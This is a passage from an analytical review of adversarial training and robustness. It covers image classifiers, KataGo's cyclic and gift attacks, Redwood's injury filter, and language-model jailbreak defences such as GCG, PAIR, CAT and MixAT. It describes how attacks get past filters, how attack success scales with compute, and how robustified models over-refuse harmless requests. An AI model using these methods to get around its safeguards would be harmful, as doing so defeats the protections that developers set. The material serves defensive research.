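Another comparison in the supplement gives 55.8% accuracy when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 16 and 27.7% when the limit is 8. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so it can't make the attacker weaker. The labels may be swapped, but that wouldn't explain why, at both limits, all seven methods also did better against an attack with 50 steps than against one with 20. A longer search should do at least as much damage. Most likely, the attacks in the test were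 badly tuned or aimed at some other network. The ranking of methods may still be right, but the absolute accuracies are poor evidence of robustness.

### New attacks with an old perturbation set

The nine attacks in CAD's ImageNet-100 test are less varied than they sound. Each can change any pixel value by at most 4 and finds harmful changes by following the gradient of the loss. BIM is essentially PGD without the random start. MIM adds momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, and DIM randomly resizes the picture during the search. All nine search the same set of perturbations, which the defender had already encountered with PGD, so none of the later eight is really new.

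The other tests also include many closely related attacks. About thirteen of the 30 attacks in the benchmark of Peng, Zhou and colleagues are variants of FGSM or PGD, which helps to explain why plain adversarial training on some of the attacks worked fairly well against others. The ten-attack ImageNet sequence includes the related attacks FGSM, BIM, PGD and DIM. CAD's CIFAR-10 sequence is a better test, because changing one pixel completely is quite different from changing every pixel slightly. Accuracy fell as the attacks in that sequence became more varied.

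The plug-in defender learned something about small pixel changes from ten pictures, but almost nothing about StAdv, the warping attack, from the same number. After training on ten warped pictures, it classified only 11.5% of other warped pictures correctly, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. With a larger version of BERT, it reached 17.4%.

### Test pictures aimed at the old classifier

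A defence can do very well on a fixed set of attacked pictures without becoming any more robust. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 features, a classifier trained on one clean point got about 47% right when the attacker targeted it. A replacement trained on a single attacked point and its correct label correctly classifies over 99.9% of points aimed at the old classifier, but only about 41%, give or take eight percentage points, when the attacker targets the replacement instead.

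Testing both classifiers on the same attacked points would show an improvement from 47% to over 99.9%, although the defender gained no robustness. A new classifier trained on one fresh clean point instead of the attacked example would have scored just as well, because the attack exploits accidental errors in the old classifier's estimate of θ, and the new classifier makes different errors. Neural networks trained on the same photographs share more of their errors, so this apparent improvement is usually smaller for them.

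Most of the published tests are open to this objection. Peng, Zhou and colleagues made all their attacked pictures with an undefended network and kept only those that fooled it. That network therefore scores 0%, and any network that makes different mistakes starts with an advantage. Wu and colleagues also aimed their main attacks at the classifier without its defender. Their defence did better against AutoAttack (49.4%) than against PGD (44.3%), although AutoAttack is normally the harder test. They explain that the undefended classifier was fooled by the first of AutoAttack's four methods, which looks for small, efficient changes, and that such changes may be easier to undo.

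In CAD's main tests, the attacker knows the original classifier but not the defence. This is why CAD can score 94.5% against PGD on CIFAR-10, far above the 73.7% record for classifiers facing attacks designed to fool them. When the attacker could also see the defence model, CAD's accuracy against PGD fell to 51.7%.

### Recognising traces and resisting changes

Attacked pictures carry traces of the program that made them. PGD, for example, leaves a faint, noise-like pattern over the whole picture, and a network can learn to recognise it. Recognising the pattern may be enough to classify the picture correctly, but it doesn't mean the network will give the same answer whatever change the attacker makes.

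CAD's own experiments indicate that its defence model relies heavily on such traces. Without the small network that chooses between the classifiers, accuracy on attacked pictures in the four-attack test stayed at 85.3%, but accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 95.8% to 55.9%. Robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the attacker can choose to leave a picture unaltered. The defence model on its own therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 55.9%.

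The complete system is accurate on unaltered pictures because the small network passes them to the original classifier. That makes the small network an obvious target. If an attacker alters a picture so that it fools the original classifier and the small network classifies it as unaltered, the defence model hardly affects the answer, and the original classifier's accuracy under PGD is 0.6%.

*Defense without Forgetting* (2024) proposes a different design, called AIR, that does not treat attacked pictures as new categories. An attacked cat still looks like a cat, so a new attack changes the style of the pictures but not the list of possible answers. AIR keeps one classifier and trains it to give consistent answers on distorted versions of the new attacked pictures, which stand in for the old ones. In a test where the attacker could see the defence, AIR learned FGSM and then PGD and ended with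 accuracies of 53.4% and 44.1%. CAD's developers report 54.2% and 48.6% for their system. These robustness figures are believable, but the defenders had as many examples as they wanted.

CAD's other test against a fully informed attacker also placed no limit on examples, and it let updates change the whole network. CAD learned three attacks related to PGD and scored 52% to 55% on each. When the developers started instead from a network already adversarially trained on generated images, CAD's updates raised that network's accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points. CAD's impressive results from few examples therefore come from tests with an uninformed attacker.

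Wu and colleagues came closest to combining the two. In a small two-round trial, the attacker could use the whole system, including the plug-in defender, to make new pictures. The defender then trained on ten attacked and ten clean pictures. Accuracy on attacked pictures was 55.5% after the first update and 64.8% after the second, which is encouraging. But both scores seem to come after the defender has learned from that round's attack, so they don't measure accuracy against the next attack. Another of their experiments gave 48.2% with the same amount of training data, so part of the improvement may be luck.

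Wang, Wang and colleagues keep the attack fixed at each stage and leave adaptive attackers to future work. Nobody outside the groups that built these defences seems to have attacked them adaptively either. An outside test would need to check for hidden weaknesses as well as measure accuracy. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, a paper on learning new classes of object under attack, found that training on a small store of old examples can lead to gradient obfuscation. Attackers can then no longer use the loss to work out how to change the pixels, so standard attacks fail even though harmful changes still exist. A defence that learns from ten pictures could have the same problem and look robust until someone tries an attack that doesn't use gradients.

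Wu and colleagues tested one such attack, Square, which makes random changes and keeps those that work. Their defender classified 79.3% of the resulting pictures correctly, but, as in their main tests, it had first trained on examples of that attack.

Recognising traces is still useful against people who download a published attack, run it on a known classifier and never check whether the altered images work on the updated one. Ten examples may be enough to stop most of these attempts. Someone who can test images on the updated system is harder to stop, as the makers of a Go program learned from opponents who kept adapting. In either case, the defender must first find the ten altered images among all the ordinary ones and label them correctly. Wu and colleagues list rapid detection among the problems they have not solved.

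## KataGo: patching a Go program against an opponent that adapts

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human, yet it can lose to a program that most amateurs beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) described the weakness, and KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding examples of it to the program's training in December 2022. Researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained versions. Most of the few-shot image defences were never tested this way.

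Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new attackers beat all of them. They chose Go because building a robust system should be easier there. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, and making a program harder to exploit need not, in principle, weaken its ordinary play.

### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

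In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the exploration. KataGo's network of December 2023 needs about 64 visits per move to play better than the best humans.

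Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It started against weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first weakness this method found was trivial. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 of its games. But when they repeated the training against KataGo with the new rule, the next attacker learned the cyclic attack, which exploits a much more serious weakness.

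In a cyclic attack, the attacker places a few stones that look almost certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker then slowly builds a wall around the ring, until there are almost no empty points beside it. For much of this time KataGo could easily save the ring, usually by capturing the stones inside it. Even a player with a few months' experience might find the right move. But KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

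The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72% at 10 million, a setting at which one move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it search each one with a billion visits, and it chose a losing move in all five. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits.

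### Training on positions from the attack

From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions in which the trap was already partly built. Online players found other versions of the trap, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played both sides of these games, so the training needed no copy of the attacker. The hand-written positions served as observed attack examples, and the games played from them as generated variants.

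Even a small share of seeded games amounts to a lot of data. KataGo generated about 1.26 billion training samples between the last network before the change and the network of May 2024, according to the sample counts in a longer 2024 version by Tseng, McLean and colleagues. If between 0.08% and 0.3% of them came from the seeded games, that is roughly one to four million samples, or fewer if these games are shorter because they start midway.

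The repair worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against repaired networks for another 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one V100 graphics processor). The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

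Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, which had received three to five times as much of this special training as the May 2023 network.

| KataGo network | Attack | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no repair | original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
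| December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | retrained cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

The introduction to the 2025 paper reports that a retrained attacker won 92% of its games using 8% of the defender's compute, but it does not give the search setting, so the figure is hard to compare with those in the table.

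In February 2024, between the last two networks, Wu made another repair by adding positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network. The cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's fell from 91% to zero over 200 games at 512 visits. This repair took effect faster than the first one, which had needed several hundred million training steps to make much difference.

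Tseng and colleagues then took the retrained attacker of May 2023 and trained it further against the repaired network. After 293 GPU-days it was winning most of its games again, with longer and larger rings than before. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped. The 293 GPU-days are about 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days it took to train KataGo's May 2024 network.

The percentages in the table are higher because they count all of the attacker's training, including that of its predecessors. KataGo's total includes the training it needed to learn Go in the first place. The comparison therefore shows that finding a weakness in KataGo takes much less training than building KataGo, but it is little help in judging how much training an attack takes relative to a repair.

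### The gift attack

The gift attack does not require a ring. Tseng and colleagues found it by starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings, hoping it would discover a different attack.

The attacker arranges the stones so that KataGo gives away two of its own for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost, and KataGo's position collapses. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks every point where the rule forbids a move.

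The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its success rate dropped sharply above about 1,000 visits. It depends on KataGo searching far enough ahead to choose the exchange but not far enough to reach its outcome, which is hard to arrange when the search is deep.

The earlier repairs probably did not cause this weakness, because older networks misjudged the same positions when Wu checked them after Tseng and colleagues told him about the attack. Nobody had found the weakness while the cyclic attack was available.

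### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people writing down positions for KataGo to learn from during its ordinary training. Tseng and colleagues also tried iterated adversarial training, which needs no Go expert. They started from the unrepaired network of June 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the defender trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender.

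| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the attacker faced in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The defender learned each attack quickly. In the first round, its win rate at 300 visits per move stopped rising after 14 of the 61 GPU-days, and the researchers continued training only because they hoped to reach 100%. In every round, the defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It seldom won all of them, although its opponent played Go very badly, and it still often lost with only four visits.

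Each version of the defender also beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, as long as it had at least 16 visits. The researchers put this down partly to the training data, which still included games from every previous round. Replaying old attacks had the same effect in Dai and colleagues' image experiments.

The defender faced less variety than nine rounds suggests. From the fifth round to the eighth, the attackers never trained against a defender using more than 64 visits, and some of them did poorly even against the defender they were meant to beat. When training began in the ninth round, the defender was already winning about 97% of games at 300 visits. The 85 GPU-days that followed mainly helped it at very low search, raising its win rate at eight visits from 49% to 74%.

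The final defender still lost to new attacks. The attacker from the ninth round, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Over its whole training, this attacker had used 26% as much compute as the defender, whose total includes the compute used to train the attackers it practised on. The defender had also become slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the network it started from when both used 4,096 visits.

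However, the ninth attacker had practised on all the earlier defenders, an advantage an outsider would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers against only the final defender. The first started from the early attacker that had not yet learned to build rings, and it learned to build them. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the defender's compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The second started from the original cyclic attacker and trained for another 211 GPU-days. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

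So the nine rounds gave some protection against a new attacker when the defender searched deeply, though it is uncertain how much. Both new attackers had stopped improving, but the original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth attacker succeeded at 65,536 visits, so such a strategy existed against this defender too.

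### Changing the architecture

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups. A ring can stretch across a quarter of the board, so the network can't tell from any one small patch that the ring is closed.

To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can directly relate distant parts of the board. It learned only from games against itself, so it could not have learned the weakness from KataGo's games. They estimated that it reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professional players.

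The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, despite having beginner-level skill and no previous games against it. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. That is a lot of compute for an attack, since training the transformer itself took only 563 GPU-days.

The transformer even misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program put White's chance of winning at 80%. Swapping one stone so that the ring was no longer closed lowered the estimate to 2%. With 2,048 visits the program judged the original position correctly.

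This rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause. A much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues report that another group's hybrid of the two designs was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, though still vulnerable. They suspect the training process, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and so doesn't learn to defend a ring if none of the copies can exploit one.

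### Learning one attack and learning the class

A person who understands one cyclic attack can defend against practically all of them. The stones inside the ring may form a small diamond or a large group, and the ring may be near a corner or towards the centre, but the defender always has to notice that the ring is running out of empty points. Tseng and colleagues found that these variations barely affected how difficult the attacks were for people to stop.

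The variations made a large difference to the networks' results. The defender in the iterated training repeatedly faced rings and won nearly all its games against the attackers that built them, but then lost to an attacker that used a smaller inner group. Apparently it had learned which arrangements of stones were dangerous without learning what made them dangerous. Telling these two kinds of learning apart requires an attacker that has trained against the repaired network, because either kind is enough to beat the old attackers.

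The attacks generalised to unfamiliar opponents better than the defences did. The ninth attacker had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had learned from a separate collection of hand-written positions. The attacker still won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

The networks did learn something more general. One retrained attacker could beat the December 2023 network only by making nearly the same inner shape in every game. The original attacker had used a variety of shapes, so the repairs had probably blocked many of them. Wang and colleagues also examined an early repaired network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed or opened the ring, and found a few signals in the 26th layer of the old network that changed sharply between them. The repair had changed similar signals, so it had altered a part of the network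 that responds to rings, although the network still misjudged some rings.

More data of the same kind might eventually be enough. Wang and colleagues noticed that the attacker needed more compute for each gain in win rate against a repaired network than against the original, and they thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. But an attacker retrained for 293 GPU-days beat the May 2024 network, which is evidence against this happening soon.

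For a defender who aims to recover quickly, the compute figures from the iterated training are more encouraging than the win rates. A repair took 31 GPU-days on average and an attack took 568, about 18 times as much. With 100 GPUs each, the defender would need less than eight hours to fix a weakness that the attacker had spent almost six days finding. Retraining an existing attacker took at least 211 GPU-days, still nearly seven times as much as the average repair.

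But the defender had access to the attacking program and could play any number of games against it. Someone who runs a Go server would have only the records of lost games. She could use those records to write positions by hand, as Wu did. Tseng and colleagues consider this a more efficient use of data, but it requires someone who understands the attack. Alternatively, she could train her own attacker, but then she would have to pay to train both the attacker and the defender.

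*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, calls defending against any fixed attack "quick and easy", and Tseng and colleagues see two ways to build on this. More efficient methods of finding attacks would let a defender train on many more of them. Better training methods might let a program generalise from a few attacks to the rest of their class, which they say existing methods for Go do not do. They also mention, but did not test, defences that keep updating while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. One attacker trained against a series of newer KataGo networks over several months, but Wu added positions from that attacker to KataGo's training only afterwards. Nobody has yet measured how an attacker would fare against a defender that kept learning from its attempts.

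## Language models: does adversarial training need fewer examples at larger scale?

Tseng and colleagues' Go defender could play any number of games against each attacker. Developers who want to protect a language model often can't get examples so easily, because a person must write each attack or a program must search for it among a vast number of possible texts. This shortage would matter less if larger models could learn from fewer examples, as some researchers expect.

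### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, built for a program that continues stories. The program reads three sentences and proposes a fourth, and a classifier with 304 million parameters blocks the proposal if a character would be injured. The team hoped the filter would practically never fail, and hired people to attack it.

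The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts based on fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased examples like these to make another 12,514. Finally, contractors wrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that lowered it.

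Such examples take a long time to produce. Labellers found an injury in 62% of the tool-assisted examples, or about 3,000. A successful attack with the tool took 13 minutes on average against the original classifier and 26 minutes against the final one, so these 3,000 probably took between 650 and 1,300 hours.

The main gain was that attackers took about twice as long to fool the classifier. Without the tool, their average time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. On ordinary excerpts, it missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, the same number as before adversarial training.

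The classifier missed so few because it blocked any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of containing an injury, which meant it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. This matters little for a story generator, because the program can propose another sentence, and readers liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones. A filter this strict would be a serious nuisance in a chatbot, which can't replace a user's question with a safer one.

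Redwood's first public account of the project was optimistic, and Daniel Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) later called its tone too positive in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most contained injuries. A colleague using the tool also needed only about 40 minutes to get past the strict filter with a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies.

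Ziegler suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to spot telltale signs of the contractors' examples, much as CAD's defence model relied on traces of the attack program. The team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could keep repeating a trick that worked. He thought frequent small updates would have forced them to find new tricks.

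One member of the team also blamed the size of the model, writing in an online discussion of the results that 4,900 labels were not many for 304 million parameters and that much bigger models should be dramatically more sample-efficient. Ziegler and his co-authors were more cautious in the paper. They expected larger models to do substantially better but to leave developers in "qualitatively the same situation", since even the best models failed to understand many things that people understand.

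A reader, Quintin Pope, tried the exploding-eyes passage on GPT-3, which recognised the violence when he had it go through the text line by line. But the attackers had designed the passage to fool Redwood's classifier, so another model's success with it proves little. A fair test would need passages designed to fool the larger model.

### From 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI ran such tests on ten models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but learned from the same text, and on models from Qwen2.5, a more capable family. They turned the models into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising spam or deciding which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful, and trained each on 20,000 ordinary examples. As classifiers, the Pythia models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion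 parameters.

The main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a text. At each step, it uses the gradient of the loss to pick promising replacements for single tokens, tests 128 of them and keeps the best. The added text usually reads as nonsense. One harmless email about a failed download ended with "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched" and a few stranger tokens.

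In each round of adversarial training, the attack program made 200 new attacked examples against the current model and added them to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest unattacked. The largest Pythia model went through five rounds and so received 1,000 attacked examples, while the smallest went through sixty and received 12,000. All of these were generated variants, because the defender had the attack program.

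On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With further training, the rate fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unattacked examples usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, as the Redwood researcher had predicted, but each round required much more computation. Processing one token takes about 1,500 times as much computation with the largest Pythia model as with the smallest.

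The large models' advantage came mainly from being more robust before adversarial training. Where they started ahead, they kept their lead but did not extend it. Suppose that each round of training uses 200 attacked examples and halves the odds of a successful attack. A model that starts with an attack success rate of 80% needs seven rounds to get below 5%, while one that starts at 50% needs five. The second model needs 400 fewer examples, although both learn equally fast.

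Larger models were not always harder to attack before adversarial training. On the spam task, Pythia models with 6.7 billion parameters were easier to attack than those with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was picking the longer of two words.

The training schedule may also have favoured the large models. The number of attack steps rose from 8 to 64 over each model's training, regardless of the number of rounds. By the fifth round, the largest model was training against 64-step attacks and the smallest against attacks of about 13 steps. Some of the difference in the number of examples needed could therefore come from the quality of the examples.

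Earlier experiments by the same organisation avoided this problem by giving all models the same schedule. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* reports results for Pythia models up to about one billion parameters. In one test, attacks on the larger models succeeded 50% of the time after three rounds of training (600 attacked examples) and less than 20% of the time after ten. Attacks on the smaller models still succeeded around 50% of the time after ten rounds (2,000 examples). The test used 30 steps of GCG and training had used only ten, so the larger models had learned to resist a stronger attack than the one they trained on. FAR.AI's researchers thought size would help most where attacked examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them.

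### Attacks that were not part of the training

Howe and colleagues tested resistance to unfamiliar attacks by changing the method of attack, then the position of the added tokens.

Training on GCG also protected models against BEAST, a weaker method that builds a suffix one token at a time. Models of all sizes benefited in proportion to their resistance to GCG, so size gave no extra advantage. When models were trained on random suffixes instead, GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but large models gained little.

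In the earlier experiments, by contrast, only the larger models learned something useful from random suffixes. Howe and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes, and suspect that small models improved by learning a crude rule about odd-looking endings. Large models already resisted GCG better than such a rule would allow, and needed more sophisticated examples to improve further. So the advantage of size depends on how closely the training examples resemble the real attack.

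Large models had a clearer advantage when the attack moved to a different position in the text. After training on tokens added at the end, large models kept most of their resistance when GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through. Small models improved slowly against this attack or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model of any size reliably benefited from its training.

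A person who had learned to ignore gibberish at the end of an email would probably ignore it at the beginning too, but even the model with 11.6 billion parameters had learned a narrower rule. Companies now use far larger models, which might learn a broader rule, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### What attack and defence cost

Attackers benefit from computing power in a predictable way. Let κ be the computation an attacker spends on one input and ρ the resulting success rate. Howe and colleagues fitted the relationship

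$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\kappa^{a}$$

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. The left side is the odds of success. If a were 1, doubling the computation would double the odds. The formula has no level of spending beyond which the attack stops improving, so a model that resists 64 steps of GCG may still fail against several thousand.

Adversarial training increases the compute an attacker needs for each success. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the compute of the model's original training succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. If the original training took 100 days, the adversarial training would take about a minute and a half on the same machines, and an attack on one email would take about nine seconds.

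However, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. For every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double its previous computation to keep a 2% success rate. The defender's disadvantage was even greater when the attack differed from the one used in training.

With the same amount of defence, larger models took more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues think that the defender could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues. Their projection, like the estimates of a robustness limit for CIFAR-10, extends a trend far beyond the tested range. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, was less hopeful about an earlier version of the results. He said that defence still took orders of magnitude more computation than attack, and that although larger models were harder to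 exploit, attackers had more to gain from exploiting them.

Gleave compared the compute needed to train a model once with the compute needed to attack one input. That is the right comparison for an attacker who needs a single dangerous answer. But a spammer who needs a new suffix for every email has to run the attack again each time, while the defender trains the model only once. This leaves the defender better off than in the single-answer case, unless one suffix works on many emails.

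GCG also needs a lot of compute to make training examples. At 64 steps, it tests more than 8,000 altered texts for each one. Howe and colleagues suggested that methods that alter the model's internal numbers, which need less compute, might shift the balance towards the defender.

### Training against changes inside the model

To do calculations on text, a language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Later layers turn these lists into further lists. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, just as pixels can, so a developer can use the same repeated-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used on images.

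The training data consist of harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Let e(x) be the embeddings of the request and δ a change to them. In the version that Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use, the central part of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_{\delta}\Big[\log P_\theta(\text{harmful answer}\mid e(x)+\delta)-\log P_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid e(x)+\delta)\Big]$$

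The attack searches for the δ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible relative to the refusal. Training then changes the model's parameters θ to make the refusal more likely despite that δ. A separate term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to its original ones.

This is usually called continuous adversarial training, or CAT. A related method, latent adversarial training (LAT), also changes the activations in later layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a recipe that changes the embeddings and the activations in three inner layers. Each search takes 16 steps, and the whole training run takes 500.

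The defender needs no observed jailbreaks for this, because the program starts from the plain harmful request and produces its own variants in embedding space. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that this avoids a computationally intensive search for a strong jailbreak prompt in each training step.

Why training on altered embeddings should help against real text is less obvious, since most of them don't correspond to any sequence of tokens, but researchers have begun to offer theoretical explanations. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions related theory and experiments from 2025, in which training on actual suffixes of one length protected a model against suffixes of up to roughly the square of that length. If this holds generally, a defender can train on short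 attacks, which take less compute to generate, and still resist much longer ones.

### Robustness and refusals in recent tests

Paraphrasing a request can move its embeddings further than CAT's search would. *MixAT* (2025) proposes combining the two attacks by starting with a paraphrase that uses a ready-made persuasion strategy, then searching around its embeddings for harmful changes.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. PAIR is an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a request until the target model complies. The fifth column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeded. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

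| Training attack | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG suffixes | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Changed embeddings (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Both (MixAT) | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Both, plus GCG | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

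Training on paraphrases alone only partly protected the model against GCG, and training on changed embeddings alone only partly protected it against PAIR. MixAT's training included neither GCG nor PAIR, but the model still resisted both fairly well, so what it learned carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The attack success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test requests, so the difference between 15.0% and 7.5% would be only three requests.

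Models that became more robust also refused more harmless requests. MixAT refused about a quarter of them on Zephyr-7B. On Llama3-8B, a model of similar size, it refused 60%, up from 2% before the training. Of two versions of LAT on Zephyr-7B, one answered 93.2% of the harmless requests, but at least one attack worked on 97.5% of the harmful ones. The other cut that figure to 52.5% but answered only 38.4% of the harmless requests.

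Changing the embeddings saves a lot of computation. Training a seven-billion-parameter model against GCG suffixes took more than 100 GPU-hours, according to *MixAT*, whereas the MixAT method takes about as long as CAT. Adding GCG to MixAT multiplied its computation by eight.

Hu and colleagues looked at the variety of training requests. They point out that a model may resist an elaborate optimised attack and still answer a harmful request that is phrased in the past tense or written in another language. They attribute such failures partly to training sets too small to represent the range of natural language, and partly to the high sample complexity that Schmidt and colleagues proved for robust learning.

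To remedy this, Hu and colleagues give a harmful answer to a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, and have it write requests that might produce that answer. They generated 1,000 requests for each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best for each, and ran CAT on the resulting 1,600. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods achieved with the same number of training updates. The gain therefore probably comes from the new requests, just as adding distinct pictures helped on CIFAR-10.

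They also prove a limit on how much error the generated requests can introduce. If the loss never exceeds M, and the probability distributions of generated and real requests differ by at most ε on average, then the average worst-case losses on the two differ by at most 2Mε. This is reassuring only if ε is small, which is hard to check for requests that attackers have yet to invent. One of the tests used the same generator as the training, so it did not test the model against an unfamiliar attack.

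Training on text attacks can work better than training on changed embeddings. *SecPO* (2026) compares the two as defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads. After simple training on a fixed set of text attacks, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% to 7.0% for six versions of training with changed embeddings. In one of the six, raising the number of search steps from five to ten cut the rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 83.0% to 69.7%.

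### Is poor robustness only poor sample efficiency?

Commenters on Gleave's 2023 essay disagree about what such results mean for training future systems. Their dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot is then trained to score highly with the reward model. The reward model is the kind of overseer that worried Gleave, because training can exploit its mistakes.

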